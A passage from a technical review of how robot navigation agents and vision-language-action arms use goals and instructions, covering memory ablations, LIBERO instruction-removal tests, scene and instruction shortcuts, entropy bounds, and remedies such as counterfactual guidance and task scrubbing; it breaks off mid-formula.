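These differences between formats have several possible causes, and memory is the easiest to isolate. When the researchers erased the modular system's map after every goal, its SPL fell from 17.6 to 9.4 and its success rate from 26.4% to 21.2%. Without memory it was less efficient than the chain, so its advantage in SPL came from remembering the house. Memory can also help the agent choose the right object by letting it compare a description with every chair it has seen.

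Erasing the single network's memory only lowered its SPL from 9.4 to 9.0. In one run, this agent passed a bathroom cabinet on its way to another goal. When it later had to find that cabinet, it explored new rooms instead of going back. Unlike the blind agent, which could hardly navigate without a long memory, this one could see, and training apparently didn't teach it to use what it had seen earlier.

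The effect of pretraining is harder to separate from that of format. The image policy started with a network that could already match views, while BERT had never connected words with images. The gap between 48.2% and 17.1% may therefore be due as much to these networks as to the difference between pictures and sentences. Khanna and colleagues attribute the poor results on descriptions to CLIP, which they say misses what distinguishes one object from another. That can't be the whole explanation, since the modular system also used CLIP to match descriptions and did better than the chain. But the modular system also had the advantage of receiving the object's category along with the description or image.

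Names also have an advantage because the robot can succeed by reaching any object of the category, as with the mug. Scoring every format by whether the robot reached an object of the right category would show how much of the gap comes from this advantage.

The descriptions may be ambiguous too. The researchers had one model describe the object's appearance, then had ChatGPT write the final description from that text and the positions of nearby objects in a single view. One description places a grey couch on the left side of the room, which is true only from some directions. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from these particular descriptions and not from language as a format.

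### How to train a shared goal space

The single network relied on CLIP to give names, descriptions and images a common form. In *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, Myers, He and colleagues (2023) instead trained the goal encoders for a robot arm's own tasks in a toy kitchen. Their method, GRIF, uses one encoder for instructions and another for images. Each produces a list of numbers z, and a shared policy π(a | s, z) chooses the action a from z and the current camera image s. If an instruction and an image goal for the same task give nearly the same z, the policy can treat them alike.

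GRIF's image encoder receives both the starting image and the goal image. An instruction such as "move the pan to the left" describes a change, and the goal image alone doesn't show where the pan started. When the researchers left out the starting image, the robot failed almost completely.

The encoders learn by contrast. For each instruction, training raises its similarity to the images from its own demonstration and lowers its similarity to images from other demonstrations, known as negative examples. The loss to minimize is

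L = −log [ exp(C⁺/τ) / ( exp(C⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(Cᵢ⁻/τ) ) ]

where C⁺ is the similarity of the correct pair, Cᵢ⁻ is the similarity of the instruction to the i-th negative example, and the constant τ controls how much small differences matter. A second term does the same for each pair of images, with instructions from other demonstrations as the negative examples.

This loss allows a shortcut. Suppose the instruction is to put the knife on the towel, in a scene that also contains a pepper and a pot. If all the negative examples come from other scenes, the encoders can pick out the correct images just by checking which ones contain these four objects. The loss is then close to zero, although the encoders can't distinguish moving the knife from moving the pepper. In an article with the same title as the paper, He and Myers (2023) report that when they drew negative examples at random, the encoders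 often aligned instructions and images by scene and not by task.

To remedy this, the researchers took up to half of the negative examples from the same scene. If three of these look just as similar to the instruction as the correct images do, the fraction in the formula is at most 1/4 and the loss is at least log 4, or about 1.39. The encoders can reduce the loss only by learning what changed in each demonstration. The researchers filled half of each batch with random demonstrations and the other half with demonstrations in the order they were stored, which kept those from the same scene together. Their five ablations on the robot tested other parts of the method, so they don't show how much this remedy improved the robot's success rate.

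A shared space also has to leave out whatever only one format can express. Myers and colleagues give the example "pour the water slowly", which GRIF handles poorly because images of the start and end don't show how fast the water flowed.

Other navigation models handle multiple goal formats differently. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that ViNT (2023) adapted to new kinds of goal by replacing its goal encoder, and that OmniVLA (2025) trained on about 10,000 hours of data with varied goal formats. *VEGA* (2026) describes a model that converts text, parts of images and target positions into tokens (the units a language model processes) and puts them in one input sequence.

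### Whether training on one format helps another

GRIF provides the clearest evidence that it can. Only 7,000 of its demonstrations had written instructions, but the robot could also learn from another 47,000 without them by treating an image from later in the recording as the goal. Leaving out the unlabelled demonstrations significantly reduced the robot's success at following instructions. Myers and colleagues observed that this was mainly because it handled objects less well, not because it misunderstood the instructions more often. Practice with image goals therefore improved the movements that both formats require, while the robot learned the meaning of instructions mostly from the labelled demonstrations and CLIP.

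*GOAT-Bench* offers a reasonably fair comparison for names, because the chain's name policy and the single network both used CLIP for the goal and the camera view. Their success rates were almost identical (25.8% and 25.7%), so adding descriptions and images to the training brought no visible gain. The added formats may still have helped, because the single network probably had less practice with names. It trained for 500 million steps across all three formats, while the name policy trained for 300 million steps on names alone. The comparison for images is less informative, because the single network also lacked the pretrained view-matching network.

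*Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) claims broader transfer. Its model learned from 15.6 million samples, including route instructions, coordinates, object names, descriptions of people to follow, driving data and questions about images. It has no mode for image goals. The larger version succeeded on 76.5% of RxR routes in new buildings, and the smaller one found 75.6% of named objects in another set of houses. These are strong results for one model, but they could come from the amount of data or the pretrained image-and-text model it was built on, rather than from the mix of goal formats. The report's ablations vary the amount of data and the treatment of past images, but don't compare the model with versions trained on a single format.

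When following a person, Qwen-RobotNav kept track of its target better than specialized systems but completed fewer attempts successfully (77% to 79%, against 86% for the best specialized tracker). The Qwen team suggests that training on many tasks led to this trade-off.

### Which formats remain hardest

*An Efficient and Multi-Modal Navigation System with One-Step World Model* describes a robot that learns nothing about goals. It scores its predicted views by a different rule for each goal format, so how the goal is used can change without changing what the network has learned. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 72.7% of attempts with images, 69.3% with sentences and 50.0% with coordinates. The result for sentences depended heavily on the pretrained model that compared them with the predicted images, and success was only 59.3% and 61.3% with two alternatives.

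For image goals, the robot received a series of pictures taken along the way, so its next target was always nearby. That ranking therefore doesn't show that images are the easiest format. In the same simulated tests, OmniVLA did best with sentences (62.7%) and worst with images (36.7%). On a real robot, with 25 trials per format, the prediction system scored 80% with images, 76% with coordinates and 68% with sentences.

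Two projects allow a more direct comparison of names, descriptions and images. *AnyGoal* (2026) reports results on *GOAT-Bench* for one or more robots guided by pretrained models. In *HM3D-M³*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) had teams of two to four robots search for three to five objects in any order. They tested two of their own systems, HiGA and LaViRA-M³. HiGA learns which robot should look for which object. It recognizes objects using an object detector for names, CLIP for descriptions and point matching for images. LaViRA-M³ has no training in navigation and uses one image-and-text model, Qwen3.5-27B, to interpret every format. The two projects used different tests, so success rates can be compared across formats within each project but not between projects.

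| System | Names | Descriptions | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyGoal, one robot | 54.3% | 34.5% | 37.0% |
| AnyGoal, three robots | 63.1% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| HiGA | 53.0% | 40.2% | 18.8% |
| LaViRA-M³ | 38.6% | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| LaViRA-M³ with HiGA's narrower camera | 32.6% | 27.6% | 27.8% |

Names were the easiest format in every row except LaViRA-M³ with its own camera. AnyGoal's results suggest that this is partly because names are ambiguous. Any chair is quicker to find than one particular chair, so extra robots make less difference. A third robot helped with descriptions and images but not with names, for which two robots did slightly better (66.0%). Recognition was still a bigger problem than searching. About 80% of the two-robot team's failures were false stops, and about 20% came from running out of time.

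Images were by far the hardest format for HiGA, and its method of comparison seems largely responsible. Its point matcher never confirmed the object in about 44% of the image goals HiGA missed. LaViRA-M³, which judged the match with a general-purpose model, did better on images even with the same camera as HiGA. *CGFM-Nav* (2026) also found that MSGNav, another navigation system, had a lower success rate on images when it used Qwen3-VL-8B (46.6%) than when it used the larger GPT-4o (59.1%).

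Overall success rates on *GOAT-Bench* have risen sharply. *NavHarness* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose models tools for moving, mapping and keeping notes, without training them to navigate. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the system reached 83.7% of its goals, compared with 29.5% for the chain of policies on the same set of unfamiliar categories. Memory still matters, since success with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell from 81.5% to 66.8% when the system could not carry its map and notes from one goal to the next.

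Without the external map and notes, however, Opus 5 did worse when it kept everything in one long conversation (54.9%) than when it started afresh for each goal (58.9%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that old goals and observations competed with information relevant to the current goal.

Notes can also clarify an ambiguous description. In one house, the goal was a dresser "above the staircase handrail". An agent without notes from earlier runs went upstairs, but the dresser was in a room with a freezer. The agent with notes had a record linking that phrase to the right dresser and went straight to its room.

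## Robot arms that act on the scene instead of the instruction

At forks in a route, Uni-NaVid almost never changed its actions to suit the instruction, perhaps because it could do well in training while ignoring instructions. This explanation is easier to test with a robot arm, because the objects the arm needs are usually in view from the start. Researchers can delete the instruction and see whether the arm still completes the task.

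Many of these arms run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Engineers build a VLA on a pretrained image-and-text model, hoping the robot will be able to use what that model learned about language and images. OpenVLA-OFT predicts movements directly. π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, add an action module, a separate network that refines random numbers into a short sequence of movements.

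### The LIBERO tasks

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) contains 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations of each. VLA researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks. In Spatial, the robot has to put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and the correct bowl depends on its position. Each task in Object involves picking up a different object, and the tasks in Long have several steps. In Goal, the objects and their arrangement stay the same and only the task changes, such as putting the bowl in the drawer or on the stove.

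Liu and colleagues trained smaller networks on these tasks and found that a full description of the task worked no better than an encoding of its ID. Those robots could apparently do just as well by treating the instruction as a label.

### Removing the instruction

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLAs that had learned the LIBERO tasks with instructions. The table gives their success rates with and without an instruction.

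| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6% | 98.4% | 94.5% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% | 69.1% |
| π0.5 | Given | 98.8% | 98.2% | 92.4% | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| π0.5 | Removed | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% | 51.7% |
| π0 | Given | 96.8% | 98.8% | 85.2% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| π0 | Removed | 28.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% | 3.4% | 18.5% |

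Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time and π0.5 51.7%. On Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, both succeeded only about 10% of the time, as would a robot that picked one of the ten tasks at random and performed it perfectly.

The goal is a sentence in all four suites, and a single OpenVLA-OFT network learned all of them, so the goal's format can't explain why removing the instruction matters so much more on the Goal suite. The likely reason is that the scene reveals the task in the other suites.

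π0's low scores might suggest that it depends more on language. But it learned with real instructions, so an empty one may simply have disrupted its movements. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead gave π0 the same generic command, such as "do something", for every task, and it succeeded about 26% of the time. With an added method for steering its actions, π0 reached 62.5% on the same uninformative command, though only 5.4% on Goal. The scene was evidently enough for most of the other tasks.

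Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, avoided this problem by training a VLA without instructions from the start. It succeeded on 90.2% of attempts in Spatial, 99.6% in Object, 86.0% in Long and 9.8% in Goal. On 24 tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, its success rate was 44.6%, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions. These results show how much a robot can learn from the scene alone, but the tests by Fang and colleagues are still needed to show whether a robot trained with instructions ignores them.

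*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports a different pattern for OpenVLA-OFT, whose success dropped sharply only on Long when the instruction was blank. The paper suggests that longer tasks require more guidance. The other evidence supports Fang and colleagues. The model that Lian's team trained also did well on Long and failed on Goal. When Dong, Han and colleagues translated the instructions into nine other languages (*When Does Language Matter?*, 2026), OpenVLA-OFT's success on Goal fell from 97.9% to between 6.4% and 15.2%, while its success on Long stayed at or above 65.0%.

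### A new instruction in a familiar scene

A robot that can complete a task without an instruction might still follow an instruction when given one. To test this, Fang and colleagues wrote new instructions for LIBERO scenes. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual"), has 50 feasible tasks that the robot has rarely or never trained on in the given scene. For example, the robot may have to pick up an object that was only in the background during training.

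π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old one in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% and the old one in 78.6%. The four policies that Jiang and colleagues tested had behaved in much the same way.

To test whether the robots failed because they lacked the skill to perform the new tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the old target from the scenes of one suite and kept the new instructions. Average success across the three models doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%, and π0.5 improved from 24.4% to 54.4%. The robots also touched the right object more often (64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%). So they could perform many of the new tasks but tended to go for the familiar object when it was there. OpenVLA-OFT still reached only 14.4%, so it must have had other difficulties too. Removing an object also makes the scene less cluttered, so a useful control would be to remove an unrelated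 object instead.

The researchers saw similar behaviour on a real arm. They trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The robot went for the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when asked for the left one, and in 7 of 10 when asked for the right. In another scene, it had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, the robot often added the banana too.

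### How much information the instruction adds

An instruction can only be as useful as the scene leaves room for. Information theory makes this precise with entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Let v be the camera image, l the instruction and a the action. Then H(l | v) is how uncertain the instruction remains after one sees the image, and H(l | v, a) is how uncertain it remains after one sees the action as well. The difference is the information that the action and the instruction share, given the image:

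I(a; l | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | v, a)

The last term can't be negative, so

I(a; l | v) ≤ H(l | v)

An instruction in words adds only what the robot can't infer from the image. If every scene with a drawer comes with the instruction "open the drawer", it adds no information.

Suppose that 95 of 100 demonstrations in a kitchen are of picking up the blue mug and 5 are of picking up the red one. The image leaves

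−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

for the instruction to supply. Ten equally likely tasks, as in Goal, leave log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The experiment with the three cups, where one task had 20 demonstrations and the others had one each, left about 0.53 bits.

These figures apply before the robot moves. Once the arm is reaching for the red mug, the image reveals much of the instruction. If 10 of the 200 images in a demonstration leave 3.3 bits of the instruction undetermined and the rest leave none, the average is 0.17 bits per image. This fits a finding by Dong and colleagues that translating the instruction changed the network's internal activity mainly at certain steps of a task.

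The same bound limits how much a policy loses in training by ignoring the instruction. Suppose the training loss is the average of −log₂ π, which penalizes the policy for giving the demonstrated action a low probability. The lowest possible loss is H(a | v, l) for a policy that uses both inputs and H(a | v) for one that uses only the image. The gap between them is also equal to I(a; l | v), so

H(a | v, l) ≤ H(a | v) ≤ H(a | v, l) + H(l | v)

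In the kitchen with two mugs, a policy that ignores its instruction can therefore come within 0.29 bits of the best possible loss.

Training won't necessarily produce such a policy. Using the instruction never raises the lowest possible loss and usually reduces it slightly. To predict a shortcut, one must also assume that training favours rules based on the image, perhaps because they are simpler or quicker to learn. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives the bound on the loss but asserts this bias without proving it. The bound also applies only approximately to the VLAs described here, which are trained with different kinds of loss.

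Lian and colleagues measured the gap on two large datasets from real robots. The training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these losses comparable, although the first is over 60% higher. Success rates differed much more in a simulator that looked different from the training scenes, where the model without instructions almost never succeeded and the one with them succeeded 55.2% of the time.

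Instructions often add little information in robot datasets. In an earlier paper, *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025), Xu, Zhu and colleagues point out that each demonstration pairs many images and actions with one sentence. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit in which fewer than 2% of the instructions in robot datasets were linguistically unique. But repeated instructions don't create a shortcut by themselves. Goal also has only ten tasks, but a robot can't tell from the starting scene which one to perform.

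*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) identifies another source of shortcuts. Large robot datasets combine smaller collections that each have little variety and differ greatly from one another. The background may then reveal which collection an image came from, and so which tasks are likely.

### Tracing a visual cue through the network

Different networks can learn different strategies from the same demonstrations, so the data can't fully explain these shortcuts. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on two Spatial tasks, each with its own camera viewpoint. They then swapped the viewpoints, so that the instruction indicated one task and the viewpoint the other.

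When the viewpoints differed most, π0 attempted the task that matched the viewpoint in 99% of swapped trials, and π0.5 did so in all of them. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never took this shortcut, but it completed the instructed task in only 10% of these trials. Replacing its image-and-text model with others generally made shortcuts more common.

To find out where the viewpoint takes effect, Gerigk and colleagues compared the network's internal activity h in a swapped trial with its average activity for the two training combinations. One average, c_task, comes from the combination with the same instruction, and the other, c_cue, comes from the one with the same viewpoint. They defined the action margin as

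m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between two patterns of activity. The margin is −1 if the activity matches the instructed task and +1 if it matches the task suggested by the viewpoint. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, the margin closely tracked how often the robot took the shortcut (rank correlation 0.83).

The researchers then blocked one source of information at a time, such as the images or the instruction, from reaching the part of the network that produces actions. They did this layer by layer and measured how the margin changed. In the early layers, images pushed the activity towards the task suggested by the viewpoint. In SmolVLA, the instruction pushed it back in later layers. In models prone to the shortcut, the instruction's effect was weak or even in the wrong direction.

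Blocking information is an intervention, so this is stronger evidence than a probe alone would give. However, Gerigk and colleagues measured its effect on the network's internal activity, not on the robot's movements. The results suggest that a network can encode the misleading cue and still avoid the shortcut if later layers use the instruction to correct for it.

VLAs that take shortcuts can still respond to language. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, changed the instructions given to π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.7. They then restored the models' original internal activity layer by layer to see where the change mattered. Reversed direction words and empty instructions had strong effects, while rewording had little. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene also had little effect, which is surprising if the robot uses the name to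 find its target. Wulff and Cangelosi measured how far the predicted movements departed from the demonstration, so their results show that words affect the movements, but not that the robot interprets them correctly.

### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Fang and colleagues propose a remedy, counterfactual action guidance, that leaves the VLA itself unchanged. At each stage of the task, the system predicts one movement with the instruction, a_with, and one without it, a_without. It then exaggerates the difference:

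a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

With ω = 1, this is the VLA's usual action. A larger value strengthens the effect of the instruction. Suppose the robot would move 10 centimetres to the left without an instruction and 4 centimetres to the left with one, so the instruction shifts the movement 6 centimetres to the right. With ω = 1.5, the shift becomes 9 centimetres, and the robot moves 1 centimetre to the left. With ω = 3, the shift becomes 18 centimetres, and the robot moves 8 centimetres to the right.

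The movement without an instruction can come from the same VLA or from a separate model trained only on images. The table shows how each version affected π0.5 on LIBERO-CF, with ω = 1.5.

| System | Touched the instructed object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Guidance using the same model | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Guidance using a separate model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

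With the separate model, the robot's success rate fell by 24.7 percentage points on the old task but rose by only 8.5 points on the new one. Guidance can weaken a habit, but it can't teach the robot a skill it lacks. Very high values of ω also made the movements less accurate. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) points out that guidance amplifies every effect of the instruction, even if the words only trigger a location remembered from training.

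A few extra demonstrations can help as much as guidance, or more. On the real arm, π0.5 put a cup in a basket in 0 of 10 trials with no demonstrations of that task, 2 with one and 8 with two. With guidance, it succeeded in 0, 6 and 8. For picking up the left cup, the counts were 0, 1 and 4 without guidance and 0, 3 and 8 with it. Guidance was most useful when the robot had one or two demonstrations of the task.

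### Changing how the robot learns

*LangForce* is also the name of a training method, which rewards the policy for making its actions depend on the instruction. During training, the network predicts actions both with and without access to the instruction. The method aims to increase

log [π(a | v, l) / p(a | v)] = log p(l | v, a) − log p(l | v)

where p(a | v) is the probability of the action given only the image. The right-hand side measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction after seeing the action. An action that would be equally likely under any instruction scores zero.

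In the simulator where the standard model succeeded 55.2% of the time, this method succeeded 66.5% of the time. The architecture change it requires raised success to only 57.5% by itself, so most of the gain came from the new training objective. On RoboCasa, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%.

Gerigk and colleagues instead make visual cues less convenient to use, a method they call task scrubbing. They add a small classifier that learns to predict the task from the processed images. At the same time, training adjusts the visual part of the network to make the classifier fail. The total loss is

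L = L_action + w · L_task

where L_task is the classifier's error and w sets the strength of the method. The classifier learns to reduce L_task, but the training signal changes sign before it reaches the visual part, which therefore learns to increase it.

Scrubbing raised π0's success rate with swapped viewpoints from 0% to 48% and eliminated the shortcut. SmolVLA's rose from 10% to 73%. For π0.5, scrubbing worked in only two of three training runs, and average success with the original viewpoints fell from 66% to 45%.

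Scrubbing doesn't remove the cues, since probes trained afterwards could still identify the task from the processed images. Gerigk and colleagues think it keeps changing how the network represents the cues during training, which makes the instruction a more reliable guide. Penalizing attention to the images worked less well, and π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of swapped trials.

So far, the researchers have tested scrubbing only on pairs of tasks. They also chose w partly by how well the robot did on swapped trials, which an engineer can't run in advance without knowing which shortcut the robot will learn.

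*APT* seems to take the opposite approach, first training the action module without instructions. It then adds new layers and the instructions, and trains the whole network. Xu and colleagues argue that an untrained action module quickly learns visual shortcuts and sends back training signals that damage the image-and-text model's knowledge of language. A module already trained to produce movements should do less damage.

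They tested this on simulated tasks in which the robot had to pick up a named object and put it in a container. Adding the first stage raised success with unfamiliar objects from 56% to 84%, and with unfamiliar containers from 66% to 92%. On a real arm, the finished system succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with unfamiliar objects and containers, compared with 9 of 20 for π0.5. The simulated comparison is better evidence for the training method, because π0.5 also differs from the finished system in design and training data.

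Pretraining the action module seems to help in some way besides protecting the language model. Even when Xu and colleagues blocked the action module's training signals from reaching the language model, success with unfamiliar objects was 74% with pretraining and 58% without it.

Lian and colleagues consider better data the more fundamental solution. They recommend collecting demonstrations in scenes that allow several tasks, so that the robot needs its instruction to know which one to do. Goal already has such scenes, and π0.5 does use its instructions there, since its success rate falls from 98.0% to 10.2% without them. But when Xu and colleagues changed Goal's instructions to name a different object from the same scene, π0.5 never succeeded. It had apparently learned to tell the ten familiar instructions apart, but not to apply their words to a new task.

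## Robot arms that use an object's name to recall a place

π0.5 may have failed with Goal's changed instructions because it had learned only where each familiar one leads. If the milk stood in the same spot in every demonstration of "pick up the milk", the arm can go to that spot whenever it receives the word "milk", without finding any milk in the camera image. Unlike an arm that follows the scene, this one does respond to its instruction.

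### Benchmarks that move the objects

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much vision-language-action models had memorized by changing the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task, or the surroundings. Models that completed over 90% of the original tasks often completed none when the objects' positions or the task changed. An arm told to pick up the salad dressing reached for the dressing's usual spot even when that spot held alphabet soup or was empty.

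Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, point out an error that affects the benchmark's scores for changed instructions. The released code took the instruction from a file name, so the robot received the original words while the simulator scored the new task. With this corrected, π0.5 still completed only 11.0% of the new tasks in the Object suite. A scripted program that knew the objects' true positions completed 90%, so most of the tasks were feasible. The error did not affect the tests that only move objects.

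*LIBERO-Plus* covers seven kinds of change: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, wording, lighting, background and image noise. A new starting pose cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97.1% to 37.2%, while a new background cut it only to 92.4%. For several models, adding distracting objects made little difference, but moving the target caused a large drop.

Newer models do much better on this benchmark. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall, 2.1 points above π0.5. But six of the seven changes leave the target where it was, so a model can average a high score while still relying on remembered places. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor to the first benchmark, also intervenes while the robot is working.

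### Following the scene or recalling a place

Moving the named object shows that a robot has memorized something, but not whether the scene or the instruction triggers the memory. To find out which, Qing Zhang, Xuesong Li and colleagues tested two changes separately in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They swapped the named object with another while keeping the instruction, and they kept the scene but named a different object in it.

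The second change works because objects also appear in the background of other tasks. An object's training place is where it stood when it was the target, but it may stand somewhere else in another task's scene, so each strategy leads to a different spot.

| Strategy | Named object moved | Another object named in the same scene |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the scene | Original target's training place | Original target's training place |
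| Recall a place | Named object's training place (the same spot) | Newly named object's training place |
| Find the object | Named object's new position | Newly named object's current position |

The researchers tested six VLAs on five tasks from the Object suite. They recorded where the gripper first closed and counted a "reach" if it closed on the named object. A correct choice of target therefore counted even if the grasp was clumsy.

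When the named object had been moved, five of the models closed the gripper at the object's training place in 796 of 800 trials and never reached the object. π0.5 went to the training place in 121 of 200 trials and reached the moved object in 42. In 14 of those 42, the object had been moved to another task's training place, so the arm might have gone there because of its training on that task. Excluding these trials leaves 28 reaches, or 29 when the researchers repeated the trials for later tests.

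The next table shows where the gripper closed when the instruction named a different object in an unchanged scene. The remaining trials ended elsewhere.

| Model | Trials | Original target's place | Newly named object's training place | Newly named object itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
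| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The first three models mostly followed the scene, which Zhang's team calls the scene shortcut. The π models mostly went to where the new object had been in training, even though a different object was now there. The team calls this the instruction shortcut.

This can be reconciled with the finding by Jiang and colleagues that π0.5 went for the original target in 86.5% of trials. The ten tasks in the Object suite share only two training places, so recalling the new object's place often leads the arm to the old target. Zhang's team chose scenes in which the new object's place differs from the old target's.

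π0.5 can also fall back on the scene. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the object names with random nouns, it still completed 96.6% of the Object tasks, perhaps because most of those nouns had no remembered place.

In nine trials, Chen and colleagues put the wrong object in the named object's usual place and then shifted it by 10 centimetres. π0.5 followed the wrong object to its new position every time, so the arm doesn't simply replay fixed movements. It seems to recall roughly where to go and then use its cameras to grasp what it finds there.

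### Why the demonstrations allow this shortcut

Chen and colleagues compare two idealized policies, where s is the scene and l the instruction:

π_ground(a | s, l) = π(a | g(s, r(l)))

π_lookup(a | s, l) = π(a | k(l))

In the first policy, r(l) is the thing the instruction refers to, and g locates it in the scene. In the second, k(l) is the most similar training instruction, and the policy repeats the movement paired with it. If each instruction always came with nearly the same movement, both policies fit the demonstrations equally well.

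The instruction l nearly determines the target's position p, so H(p | l) ≈ 0 and the image adds little about where the target is. This is the reverse of the problem with scenes that reveal the task, where the image leaves little for the instruction to add.

More demonstrations of the same kind don't help much. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 25% to 100% of the original data, and its success rate with swapped positions or new tasks was always at least 34 percentage points lower than on the original tasks.

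Varying the layout made a large difference, however. The researchers trained a real robot arm on 400 demonstrations, either all in one layout or spread over four layouts that required different movements for the same instruction. With objects in new positions, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials after training on one layout and in 30 of 40 after training on four. A third version, which trained on matching demonstrations from two layouts in the same update, succeeded in 35. The instructions and the number of demonstrations were the same, so this is good evidence that the training data cause much of the problem.

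The layouts also have to look different. In simulation, the researchers first mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%, apparently because the policy couldn't distinguish which movement each scene required. Mirroring from left to right or adding a shift solved this.

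### Attention to the moved object

An arm that goes to the wrong place may have failed to find the object, or it may have found the object and still gone elsewhere. Zhang's team looked for signs of the second case by examining the networks' attention, which determines how much each token draws on every other token or image patch.

When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention from the bottle's name to the image patches showing it rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, π0.5's attention from the name to the object averaged 6.4 times the image average. When the instruction named something else, attention to the object was only 1.3 times the average. In the four other robot models measured, attention to the named object was 0.8 to 1.5 times the image average.

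Jiang and colleagues had shown a case in which π0.5's attention stayed on the tomato sauce after the instruction was changed to name the BBQ sauce. BBQ sauce may be an exception, because in tests by Zhang's team it drew less attention when its own name was in the instruction than when another object's name was.

Attention results, like probe results, don't show what information the arm uses, and Jiang and colleagues did not treat theirs as causal evidence.

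### Blocking the routes from instruction to action

In π0.5, the instruction can influence the movement by two routes. The action tokens can attend to the instruction directly, and they can also attend to image tokens that have attended to the instruction. Zhang's team blocked each route by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, leaving the image and the instruction unchanged.

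The table gives the results for 200 trials per condition with the named object moved, using the stricter count of reaches.

| Blocked route | Reached the moved object | Closed at its training place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 |
| Both | 4 | 86 |

The route through the image was therefore necessary for nearly all the reaches, and the direct route was preventing many more. Blocking the direct route also raised the number of completed tasks from 15 to 81. (This number can exceed the reaches because it includes tasks that the stricter count leaves out.)

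π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes when the direct route was blocked, and in 213 of a separate 250 trials when the route through the image was blocked. Either route is usually enough when the object is in its usual place, so an ordinary test can't reveal that the two routes conflict.

These tests show more than attention maps do because they change what information the network can use and measure where the gripper goes. Attention maps alone would not have revealed the effect of the direct route, because blocking it more than doubled the reaches but hardly changed the action tokens' attention to the moved object.

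The researchers tested what the direct route carries by giving the two routes different instructions. In one task, the image tokens received an instruction to pick up the orange juice, while the action tokens received an instruction for another object. In 16 of 50 trials, the gripper closed where that other object had been during training. This never happened when the action tokens received the orange juice instruction or no instruction.

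The routes are not completely separate, though. When both are blocked, no information from the instruction can reach the movement, yet the gripper still closed at the training place in 86 trials, so the scene must also draw the arm there. The direct route may carry some visual information too, because the instruction tokens receive information from the image.

The recalled place is also not stored only in the tokens of the object's name. Blocking the direct route for those tokens alone left 30 reaches, almost the same number as blocking nothing. This fits Li's earlier hypothesis, in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025), that the internal activity of the instruction's tokens as a whole encodes the robot's skills.

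Swann, Papillon and colleagues found a similar division in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026). They copied internal activity from one run into another with a different target. In π0.5, replacing what the action module reads at three neighbouring layers moved the predicted path over 70% of the way towards the other target. In all three VLAs they studied, the noun's token in the earlier layers determined which object the arm chose. Later text tokens carried information about the object's location, as did image tokens in π0.5.

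### Adjusting each route separately

Zhang's team used the blocking tests to design a correction called pathway-separated guidance. π0.5 refines each movement in ten small steps. At each one, the system predicts a direction of change v, then repeats the prediction with each route blocked:

v_g = v − v(image route blocked)

v_d = v − v(direct route blocked)

These differences measure what each route contributes. The corrected step is

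ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

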